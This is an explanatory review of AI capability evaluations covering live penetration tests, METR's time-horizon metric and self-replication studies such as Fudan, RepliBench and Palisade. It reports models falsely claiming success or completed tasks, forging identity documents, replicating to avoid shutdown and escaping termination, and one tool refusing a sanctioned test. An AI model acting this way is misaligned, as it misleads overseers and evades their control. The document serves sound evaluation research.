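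People sometimes blur this distinction when they describe a test. In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner said that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an unnamed official later said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Tom's Hardware, a technology site, reported that the test took place under simulated conditions and that Mythos worked alongside other tools. The episode is weak evidence about live networks because no account of the set-up has been published.

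### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

The Stanford-led study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, gives much more detail. Penetration testing means attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The study tested the university's computer science network, which has about 8,000 machines in 12 sections, while AISI's range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections.

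The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each and compared about ten hours of their work with the first ten hours of the new agent, ARTEMIS. Both people and agents received a student's account and worked from the same kind of machine. They had to find, exploit and report any weaknesses they could without disrupting the network.

In ARTEMIS, one AI model supervises others and gives each a specific job. A separate checking stage tries to reproduce each flaw before ARTEMIS reports it. The researchers ran one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that used several models as supervisors and Claude Sonnet 4 for the detailed work. They also tested existing agent systems, including CyAgent, a simpler research agent, and OpenAI's Codex.

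Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for seriousness, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. Testers who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it scored less. For example, a critical flaw rated 3 for detection and 3 for exploitation was worth 14 points if the tester exploited it and 10.4 if the tester only confirmed it.

| Tester | Reports | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
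| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

ARTEMIS's second place doesn't depend much on this scoring system. The version with several models also came second on seriousness alone, and third on both difficulty and the number of valid findings. The exact ranking is less certain, because ten people and one run of each agent are too few for a meaningful statistical test. The top professional had also studied the network from outside before the test machine was ready. ARTEMIS may have had an advantage too, since the researchers designed a second version of its framework after analysing how one professional approached this network. It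 isn't clear whether that was the version that came second.

According to the study's summary, some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version used GPT-5 and beat only half of the professionals. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched the agents throughout or the people who checked their findings.

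ARTEMIS also made far more false claims than the professionals. The researchers rejected two of the professionals' 71 reports and seven of ARTEMIS's 22, including one duplicate from each. Leaving out the duplicates, the false-positive rate was about 1% for the professionals and 27% for ARTEMIS, despite its built-in checking stage. In one case, ARTEMIS claimed to have logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

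A capture-the-flag challenge hides this weakness because a false claim earns no points. On a real network, the defender has to spend time checking it. An attacker also loses time on false leads, and each attempt to exploit one risks setting off an alarm. Newer models may do better, as curl's maintainers noticed with Mythos Preview, but AISI's source-code reviews suggest that the problem persists.

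The university's IT staff knew about the test and manually approved flagged actions that the network's defences would normally have blocked. They did the same for the professionals, so the comparison with ARTEMIS isn't obviously unfair. The approvals could still have helped ARTEMIS more, because it sometimes investigated as many as eight targets at once, and a burst of activity is easier to notice than one careful person. The study doesn't report how many actions staff approved for each tester, so it can't show whether they did.

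### Puzzle scores and live results

The researchers also ran the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS on the Cybench puzzles, where it solved 48.6%. CyAgent, with the same model, solved 45.9%, a difference of about one puzzle. On the university network, ARTEMIS beat half of the professionals and CyAgent came last. CyAgent stopped work in under two hours, which matters far more on a network with 8,000 machines than in a short puzzle. The Cybench scores were therefore no guide to which system would do better on the live network.

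Gray Swan, an AI security company that took part in the study, concludes more broadly that benchmarks seriously understate what AI agents can do in the real world (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*). The study supports this claim for evaluations that use a poor agent framework. Claude Code refused the task immediately, so an evaluator who tested only Claude Code would have recorded no findings. ARTEMIS got the same Claude model to cooperate without any special trick.

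But a puzzle score and a place among ten professionals measure different things. A puzzle specifies which server to attack, whereas at Stanford any weakness on any machine counted. Even if only one machine in a thousand had an obvious flaw, there would be eight to find. Jones calls the network hardened, and the university did require regular updates and firewalls, but some of the critical flaws ARTEMIS found were unchanged factory passwords on management systems. An agent can be good at finding such flaws and still be unable to reach a specific target, such as Marlow's payroll server.

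In one part of the study, the researchers tested how much it helps to know what to look for. They chose four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS varying amounts of help. It succeeded in 7 of 12 attempts when given a hint about the flaw, but in only 1 of 8 when given just background information or the machine's address. It often reported something else on the machine and moved on. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the earlier web-hacking experiments, in which agents found it harder to recognise a weakness than to exploit it.

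ARTEMIS missed some vulnerabilities because it couldn't use a graphical browser. For example, eight of the ten professionals found a way to control a Windows machine through a web page, but ARTEMIS struggled to do so. The same limitation helped it break into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Their browsers refused to load the server's outdated login page, but ARTEMIS could reach it from the command line.

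Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, agree that tests with a predefined goal miss the open-ended exploration that real penetration testing requires. Most of them work for a company that sells penetration testing. They have published a list of weaknesses, compiled by experts, that others can use to compare agents. Unlike a count of findings, the list helps to show what an agent missed. But if only people compile such a list, it may leave out flaws like the one in the old server.

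AISI's cloud exercise is even harder to compare with simulations, because the institute does not name the models or give the number of attempts. For The Last Ones, by contrast, AISI gave a success rate for each model, such as 6 in 10 for the later version of Mythos Preview.

### Simplifications that remain

Moving to a live network removed some of the idealizations in simulated tests but left others in place:

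| Idealization | AISI's cloud platform | Stanford's network |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Partly: reach forbidden data or secrets | Mostly gone: report any weakness |
| Guaranteed solution | Gone | Gone, though some flaw was very likely |
| Planted route | Gone | Gone |
| Foothold | A researcher's access | A student's account |
| No active defender | Monitoring, but no reported attempt to stop the agents | Staff approved flagged actions |
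| No penalty for noise | Remained | Remained |
| Free retries | Remained | Remained |
| Small scale | One platform | Gone: about 8,000 machines |
| Automatic scoring | Gone: engineers checked findings | Gone: people checked findings |

The student account probably mattered less than the researcher's access at AISI, because seven of the 12 sections of Stanford's network were open to the public. The defenders' tolerance is a bigger concern because it left the agents free to attract attention and try again, the advantages an intruder at a monitored company would be most likely to lose.

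The authorised tests also restricted the agents. At Stanford, the agents could not trick staff, disrupt services or touch machines outside the agreed area, all of which a criminal could do. Sophos required human approval for some actions, and its models regularly refused to help, although staff could usually get around the refusals. Even so, the agent produced 23 useful findings and cut one stage of the work from three days to three hours.

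Owners also choose which networks to test and which results to publish. Sophos picked an old network that its own testers had not examined for a while, partly to give the agent a good chance of finding something. A company whose agent found nothing would have less reason to write about it. Published successes therefore show that agents can find real weaknesses, but are a poor guide to how often agents would find them on a typical network.

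Live tests are also hard to repeat, because a responsible owner fixes the weaknesses afterwards. The Stanford researchers suggest building working copies of real networks so that others can run the same test. AISI's staging platform was close to such a copy. An evaluator could keep an unrepaired copy, run each new model on it many times, and tell the security team to respond as it would to a real intruder. The copy would still lack the ordinary activity of real users, which can hide an attacker or make a false alarm more likely.

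## Long software tasks and messier work

An AI system would need more than hacking skill to run a long project or keep itself going without supervision. METR tests this kind of autonomy mostly with software tasks and summarises the results as a time horizon. That horizon has grown very quickly, but the tasks used to measure it are tidier than most real work. In METR's 2025 study, models did worse on the messier tasks but improved about as fast on them as on the tidy ones. By late 2026, METR's original tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and the evidence from real work was mixed.

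### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks of very different lengths. A person takes about 3 seconds to pick out a certain type of file from a list of four, 56 minutes to write a script that converts data from one format to another, and eight hours to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

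METR first timed people, mostly paid professionals with about five years' relevant experience, and took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts at each task. If three engineers fix the same fault in invoicing software in 20, 30 and 45 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 20 × 30 × 45, which is 30 minutes. One very slow person raises the geometric mean less than they would raise an ordinary average. METR's researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

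AI agents then attempt each task about eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%.

An agent might succeed in 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks, 50% at two-hour tasks and 20% at eight-hour tasks. A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points, so the agent's 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour. The models in the 2025 study had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

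A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which were the only ones where retrying would have helped.

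Kwa and colleagues estimated a time horizon of 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, the best model they tested. Across models released since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months. AISI's cyber time horizon applies the same idea to hacking.

### What makes a task messy

METR listed 16 "messiness" factors to capture how real work differs from its test tasks. Two contractors and a researcher labelled each of the longer tasks, and each task got one point for every factor present.

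If Marlow asked an agent to move its payroll records to a new system, the agent could irreversibly overwrite the only good copy. Drivers would keep entering their hours during the move, so the environment would change even when the agent did nothing. The agent would have no ready-made test to confirm that the wages were right. It could also follow every written instruction but produce payslips that staff can't use. Each of these would add a point to the task's score. Another factor is an opponent who exploits the agent's errors, as an active defender would.

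METR's longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Evaluators can use this relationship to correct a test score, but it is loose, because messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length did not. Kwa and colleagues also chose the messiness factors partly because they expected them to be difficult for the models of the time, so the messiness score may fit later models less well.

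One small experiment, however, made a task harder for people but easier for an AI system. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a set of research files, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and removed the name of the report from the instructions. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name given in the instructions, which didn't quite match the report's actual name, and then guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely and found the right file more often. This was a single task, but it suggests that what slows people down doesn't always hinder an AI system.

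### A lower level with the same trend

Citing one of METR's charts, Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that no model in the 2025 study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks. But models improved at a similar rate on both halves. Kwa and colleagues found that success rates on tasks that take people less than an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025, whether the tasks were messy or not.

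A rise of 40 points means the newest models solved at least 40% of the shorter messy tasks. The 30% ceiling is for messy tasks of all lengths combined, and messier tasks tended to be longer, so length probably explains some of the low score.

AI systems can have shorter horizons on messy work and still improve at a similar rate. As with AISI's cyber horizon, a shortfall by a constant factor delays growth without slowing it. If horizons double every seven months, a tenfold shortfall on messy work would mean a delay of about two years.

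For long-range forecasts, this makes the growth rate more important than the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and estimate when models would reach one month of human work, or 167 hours. At the past rate of growth, that would take 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, models would get there only 0.6 years later, but if each doubling took twice as long, they would get there 4.8 years later.

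For a decision about a model released today, though, a tenfold error is the difference between a model that can do eight hours of work and one that can do 48 minutes.

The evidence for a similar trend also covers a narrow range of messiness. METR compared tidy tasks with slightly less tidy ones, and none were as messy as writing a research paper, let alone breaking into a company that is actively defending itself.

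### Whose time counts

METR also tried its method on five real problems that its staff had needed to fix in the organisation's own code. It gave them to three models of the time: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The code's maintainers marked the results by hand, as if deciding whether to accept a colleague's work.

Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes before anyone could use it. The range comes from only four contractor timings, so it is a rough guide at best.

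The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. The easiest job for a maintainer, adding simple comments to ten files, took under five minutes, and the models failed at it in all 30 attempts. The models knew the tools well, often better than the contractors, but struggled with the wider context of a working codebase.

The choice of human comparison can therefore change a horizon by a factor of 5 to 18. If a model succeeds half the time on jobs that take a contractor 90 minutes and a maintainer 5 to 18 minutes, either time is a correct measure of its horizon. At the same ratio, a 16-hour horizon in contractors' time would be between 53 minutes and 3.2 hours in maintainers' time.

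METR advises readers to think of its horizons as the time a new hire or freelancer would need. That comparison is often right for hacking, since someone breaking into Marlow usually knows little about its systems. A company that wants to know whether an agent could replace its own programmer should use the maintainer's time instead. For METR's main tasks, though, converting to the maintainer's time probably shortens the horizons too much, because METR designed those tasks to need little background knowledge.

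Time horizons also depend on the type of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks, although they were growing at a similar rate. METR expects benchmarks in every field to be easier than the real work, but it doesn't know how much easier, or whether the difference affects only the length of the horizons or also how fast they grow.

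### Why gradable tasks resemble training

In January 2026 METR published an account of the metric's limits by one of the 2025 study's main authors. The account's most important argument is about automatic scoring, which METR relies on to run so many attempts.

AI companies can train models on any task that a program can score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to make the kinds of attempt that pass. Companies train their models extensively this way, so any automatically scored test resembles training more closely than most real work does, even if the model has never seen that task. To avoid overestimating real-world performance at all, METR would have to build more realistic training tasks than AI companies do, which is hard.

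The argument applies directly to capture-the-flag challenges, which are scored automatically by checking the flag. In real hacking, only some outcomes are clear. An attacker at Marlow would know whether they had obtained the payroll file, but might not learn that they had set off an alarm until it was too late. Training on tasks with clear outcomes could therefore improve break-in skills much more than stealth.

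METR has some direct evidence that automatic scoring overstates what models can do. It reports on its time horizons page that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

The argument doesn't show how large the overestimate is, but it is a reason to doubt that the trends on tidy and messy work will stay parallel. More training on checkable tasks each year could increase the lead that AI systems' performance on those tasks has over their performance on other tasks. The 2025 comparison can't rule this out, because METR scored the messier half automatically too.

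The January account also warns against reading too much into a single time-horizon estimate. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A 50% success rate is also too low for handing over much real work, some of which is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 varied tasks at each length, but the original study had 170 in total. The author still trusts the long-run trend, because horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude and a twofold error hardly changes that.

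Even so, each doubling may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were barely harder for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

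### The dispute over the headline

Witkin argues that METR should have made its result on the messier half of its tasks the main finding. METR designed the messiness factors to capture how real work differs from its tasks, so by its own account the messier half is more realistic. A chart showing every model below 30% would have given a very different impression from one showing horizons doubling every seven months.

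He also thinks the human times are too long. METR had about three successful timings per task, recruited many people through its staff's professional contacts, and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed. Witkin sees the 5-to-18-fold difference in METR's own code as further evidence. He adds that if specialists would reduce the times for long tasks more than for short ones, the true growth in horizons would also be slower.

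METR had not commented when Witkin's essay appeared, but its published work addresses much of his criticism. The 2025 paper reports that AI systems succeed less often on messy tasks. It emphasises the trend because a constant error, even a tenfold one, would delay the forecast without changing the rate of growth. METR also acknowledges on its website that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work and that the times it gives for humans to complete them are probably too long.

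An independent reanalysis supports METR on the trend in time horizons and Witkin on their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One correction, accounting for failed human attempts, would lengthen the horizons by 28% to 47%. The available data couldn't show whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could affect the doubling time.

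Witkin also worries that models may have been trained on some of the tasks or solutions. In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most changed by no more than 10%, but the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply very good at the kind of optimisation problem they contain.

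METR should have given the messy result more prominence, because many readers took the horizon as a measure of what models could do at work. But 30% isn't an estimate of success at real work. It depends on where METR happened to divide the tasks, it doesn't separate the effect of messiness from that of length, and even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. Witkin's broader claim, that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the benchmark, is hard to reconcile with how little the doubling time changes under reanalysis.

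### Developers on their own projects

In 2025, METR ran a more realistic test in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, reports that the developers took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed. They had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards still believed that it had.

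In the trial, people used the AI and checked its work, so it measured something different from a time horizon. A model can succeed often and still slow its user down. Suppose a job takes an hour by hand, the AI gets it right half the time, and the developer does it by hand when the AI fails. If instructing the AI and checking the result take 15 minutes, the average time falls to 45 minutes (15 plus half of 60). If they take 40 minutes, the average rises to 70.

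AI also compares worst with people like these developers, who, like METR's maintainers, knew their own code well. A one-hour horizon measured in contractors' time might be only 3 to 12 minutes in theirs. The slowdown therefore doesn't contradict the horizons METR was reporting at the time, but it shows that treating those horizons as a measure of usefulness to experts could be badly misleading.

The result is now out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described newer estimates that leaned towards AI speeding developers up, but METR had trouble running the trial because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without it. Those were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so even this test on real work probably made AI look less useful than it was.

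### Where the evidence stands in late 2026

METR has struggled to keep its tasks up with the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) added tasks and updated its estimates, most of which stayed within their earlier confidence intervals. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest measured horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that this prediction already looked much too cautious by early March. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

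In May METR added a warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Near this limit, the choice of curve can have odd effects. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. Better performance on the easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

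In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

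We would expect this if the argument about training is right, since a program can't easily check whether a new test is useful. It doesn't prove the argument, because these tasks also differ from coding in other ways. But a model that can finish a very long programming job may still be poor at deciding which job is worth doing, and an unsupervised agent would have to do both.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI systems' time horizons are much shorter on real research work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of this gap might depend on which humans the AI is compared with. If the companies'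 figures reflect the time their experienced staff would need, and the 5-to-18-fold difference from METR's repository check applies, a gap of roughly two- to eightfold remains.

Naam also calculates that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If the calculation is right, the trends on benchmarks and real work are no longer parallel. But it is a critic's calculation, covers only four months at one company, and compares the internal data with an extrapolated horizon rather than a measured one. It still challenges the 2025 finding more directly than anything in the dispute over human times.

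METR's study of Anthropic still suggests a large practical effect. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimated that AI's contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises these findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). Part of the evidence for faster progress is an index of combined benchmark scores, which shares some of the benchmarks' simplifications.

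Models can have short time horizons on real research and still speed it up a lot, because staff can supply the judgement themselves and hand over the well-defined pieces. A model that is very useful in this way might still fail to run a whole project by itself. Outsiders can't tell from the published evidence how close Anthropic's models are to running whole projects. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

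## Replication tested in parts

An AI system that copied itself from machine to machine without human help could not be stopped by shutting down one machine. Developers and governments therefore watch for this ability, which evaluators call autonomous replication. They have mostly tested it one part at a time, or on machines they had prepared for the test. In 2025 the best models passed tests of many of the parts but failed a few essential ones. By October 2026 a model could spread a small AI system across a test network by itself, although the researchers had removed some security steps from the test.

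### What an agent would need

In 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges it meets in the real world.

AISI's *RepliBench* divides replication into four requirements. An agent needs money or computers to run on. It needs its own weights, the very large files of numbers that make up a trained model. It must install and start a working copy on the new machine. It must also keep that copy running and out of human control for a long time.

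These requirements affect one another. An agent that got into Marlow Freight's two forgotten servers would have computers it hadn't paid for, but old office servers probably couldn't run a large model at a useful speed. If they could, the extra load might lead someone at Marlow to notice the servers and switch them off.

### The Fudan study of December 2024

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two AI systems could already replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, two open-weight models that ranked well below the best of the time. Each model ran as an agent with a command line. The researchers told it to make a running copy of itself on the same machine, then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if it ended with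 a separate, working copy.

Qwen succeeded in 9 of 10 trials and Llama in 5 of 10. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 55% to almost 100% for Qwen and 19% to 81% for Llama. Some trials took more than 30 steps. In one, the agent lacked the usual tools for checking whether a network port was free, so it wrote its own, which took about seven rounds to get right. In three of Llama's trials, the agent never worked out what replication involved. One failed trial ended when the agent shut down the program running its own model because it suspected a conflict with the copy.

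The "red line" in the title refers to statements by scientists and AI companies that self-replication is a limit AI should not cross. OpenAI and Google had recently reported little risk of it in their own models. Pan and colleagues used a similar method but made their agents plan further ahead, and they argued that if weaker models could replicate, the companies' conclusions were too optimistic. This was a fair reason to suspect that the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities, but the comparison is loose because the tasks were only similar.

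Of the four requirements for replication, the study tested only installation, under very favourable conditions. The agent started in a folder that contained its weights, its own code and scripts for launching the model. The machine had eight data-centre processors, enough to run two copies at once. The agent didn't have to earn money, rent a computer or get past any security, and nobody tried to remove the copy. Leaving out the theft of weights was reasonable for these two models, since anyone can download them. Pan and colleagues left the harder version, in which an agent must first earn money and obtain processors, to future work.

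The researchers also described a system that avoided shutdown by copying itself. They had added code that responded to a shutdown signal by telling the agent to replicate, so the result shows that a person could build such a system, but it is no evidence that a model would decide to replicate.

*Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line*, a critique of the study, calls the ability to self-replicate "rather trivial" but plausibly proven, since the agent mostly copied and ran files, wrote simple scripts and checked for errors. That seems right. In March 2025 a follow-up from Fudan, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, reported that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. It used the same protocol, so it tested more models without making the task more realistic.

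### RepliBench and its simulated services

AISI's benchmark, published in April 2025, covers much more of the problem. To design it, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from an outcome to everything that must happen first. *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families, spread over the four areas:

| Area | Example task | Simplification | Early 2025 models |
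|---|---|---|---|
| Money and computers | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check | Simulated email and text confirmations; a simple identity checker | Could rent machines; failed the identity check |
| Model weights | Copy weights out of a protected system | Security of preset strength | Succeeded against simple security only |
| Installing a copy | Copy itself across a network, so that each copy can do the same | A sealed test network | Struggled |
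| Staying in operation | Set up control over a group of machines | A fixed specification to follow | Struggled |

Black and colleagues tested five leading models and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the parts. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten attempts at each task. That score is consistent with the conclusion, because if replication requires every part, failing one is enough to prevent it. AISI also said that passing every part wouldn't prove that a model could replicate.

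The identity check was one of the main obstacles. Banks and many other financial companies ask new customers for a photograph and an identity document, a procedure known as "know your customer". Every model failed AISI's version of this check, usually because its forged documents were crude. AISI expected this to change soon because image generators had improved since the test. A human accomplice could also pass the check on an agent's behalf.

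AISI simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could, and it also simulated the people the models asked for money. This kept the tests from defrauding anyone but removed much of what makes the real activity difficult. A real cloud provider can become suspicious a week after a customer signs up and close the account, and a real person can ask for their money back or call the police. The simulated identity checker probably made the test too easy as well, so the models' failure on it is stronger evidence that they lack the ability than a pass would have been that they have it.

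However, models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than inability. AISI saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation. Others stopped early despite instructions to keep going. A model's failure on one part is therefore weak evidence that it can't replicate, unless there is also good evidence that it was trying.

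### From ten attempts to one

The scores above 50% are pass@10 scores, so they are much less impressive than they look. If each attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success p, a score of exactly 50% means that

$$1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.5, \qquad p = 1 - 0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.067$$

or about 6.7% per attempt. A model could therefore reach the 50% mark while succeeding only once in every 15 attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above the mark on 15 families, but on only nine when AISI counted just the hardest variants.

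The conversion assumes that all the tasks in a family are equally hard. If they aren't, the single-attempt rate could be as high as the score, so a 50% score could mean a single-attempt rate anywhere from 6.7% to 50%. The single-attempt rate could also be as high as the score in OpenAI's pass@12 results on hacking puzzles.

Attempts aren't always independent either. An agent loses little by rewriting a faulty installation script ten times, but a bank that spots a forged document may block the name, address and account behind it, which would make a second attempt less likely to succeed than the first.

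### From four parts to a whole

Suppose a model succeeds 70% of the time in each of the four areas. If the areas are independent and it needs all of them, its chance of replicating is

$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

The arithmetic is the same as for the chained steps of a simulated network attack, but here nobody has watched the model carry out the whole chain, so it is a much bigger assumption that the steps succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, four success rates of 70% are consistent with any overall rate from 0% to 70%. The overall rate would be 70% if the failures always coincided, for instance because the model misunderstood the whole task on a bad run, and 0% if at least one step failed in every run.

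Separate tests also give the agent a clean start each time. A model that rents a computer in one task begins the next with one the evaluators chose. In a real attempt it would have to use the computer it rented, which might have too little memory for the weights. Errors like this make the true success rate lower than the product of the rates on the separate tests. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that small models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

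Being able to retry, or to choose another way of meeting a requirement, has the opposite effect. A model that succeeds on 6.7% of single attempts in every area would replicate about once in 50,000 tries if it had one attempt at each, but about 6% of the time if it had ten independent attempts at each. The test results are consistent with both figures, and which is closer to the real rate depends only on conditions outside the test.

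Testing the steps of replication separately can also miss difficulties that arise only when they are combined. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, notes that a system replicating in the real world would have to complete several actions in sequence while remaining undetected. An agent might open an account, move a large file and start a server without any one of these actions looking suspicious, but still be detected because it did all three within an hour.

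### Higher scores, same simplifications

That report also gave newer results for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. These are average success rates on part of the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier pass@10 scores.

The improvement was uneven. The best models did well at obtaining money and computers but still struggled to install copies of themselves and keep them running. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions. It added that even a model with a perfect RepliBench score might not be able to replicate, because the tasks simplify the real actions.

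A separate test, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (September 2025), compared agents in two scenarios. In one, an agent managing a busy service could legitimately make copies of itself to share the load. In the other, it faced termination and had to escape. Success rates were much lower in the second scenario, and many models scored 0%. The scenarios differ in what they encourage an agent to do as well as in difficulty, so the drop doesn't measure ability alone. But a replication score from one scenario would have been a poor predictor of the score in the other.

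### Experiments with the whole sequence

In May 2026 the American group Palisade Research reported an experiment that combined several parts of replication. An agent had to break into another computer, install a model there and start a copy that could continue the attack. The group's paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gives a success rate of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. The best rate a year earlier was about 6%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

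The 81% success rate is for copying a different model. Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so the agents installed Alibaba's open-weight Qwen instead. When Qwen models copied themselves, the larger one succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts and a smaller, newer one in 33%. In one run the smaller model moved between computers in four countries, taking about 50 minutes for each successful move. The researchers quoted in Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) said that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical". The Qwen results support that, but at success rates much lower than 81%.

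The agents had to find the weaknesses themselves, but Palisade had told them which machines to attack. Those machines were deliberately vulnerable, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. They could also run a large model, which most computers can't. Outside experts told Live Science they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known hacking techniques than about an AI getting out of control.

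Palisade built a public simulator that extends the results to an unlimited supply of such machines. In the simulation, Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The spread would also be slower if the copies ran Qwen, as they did in the experiment, because Qwen has a lower success rate.

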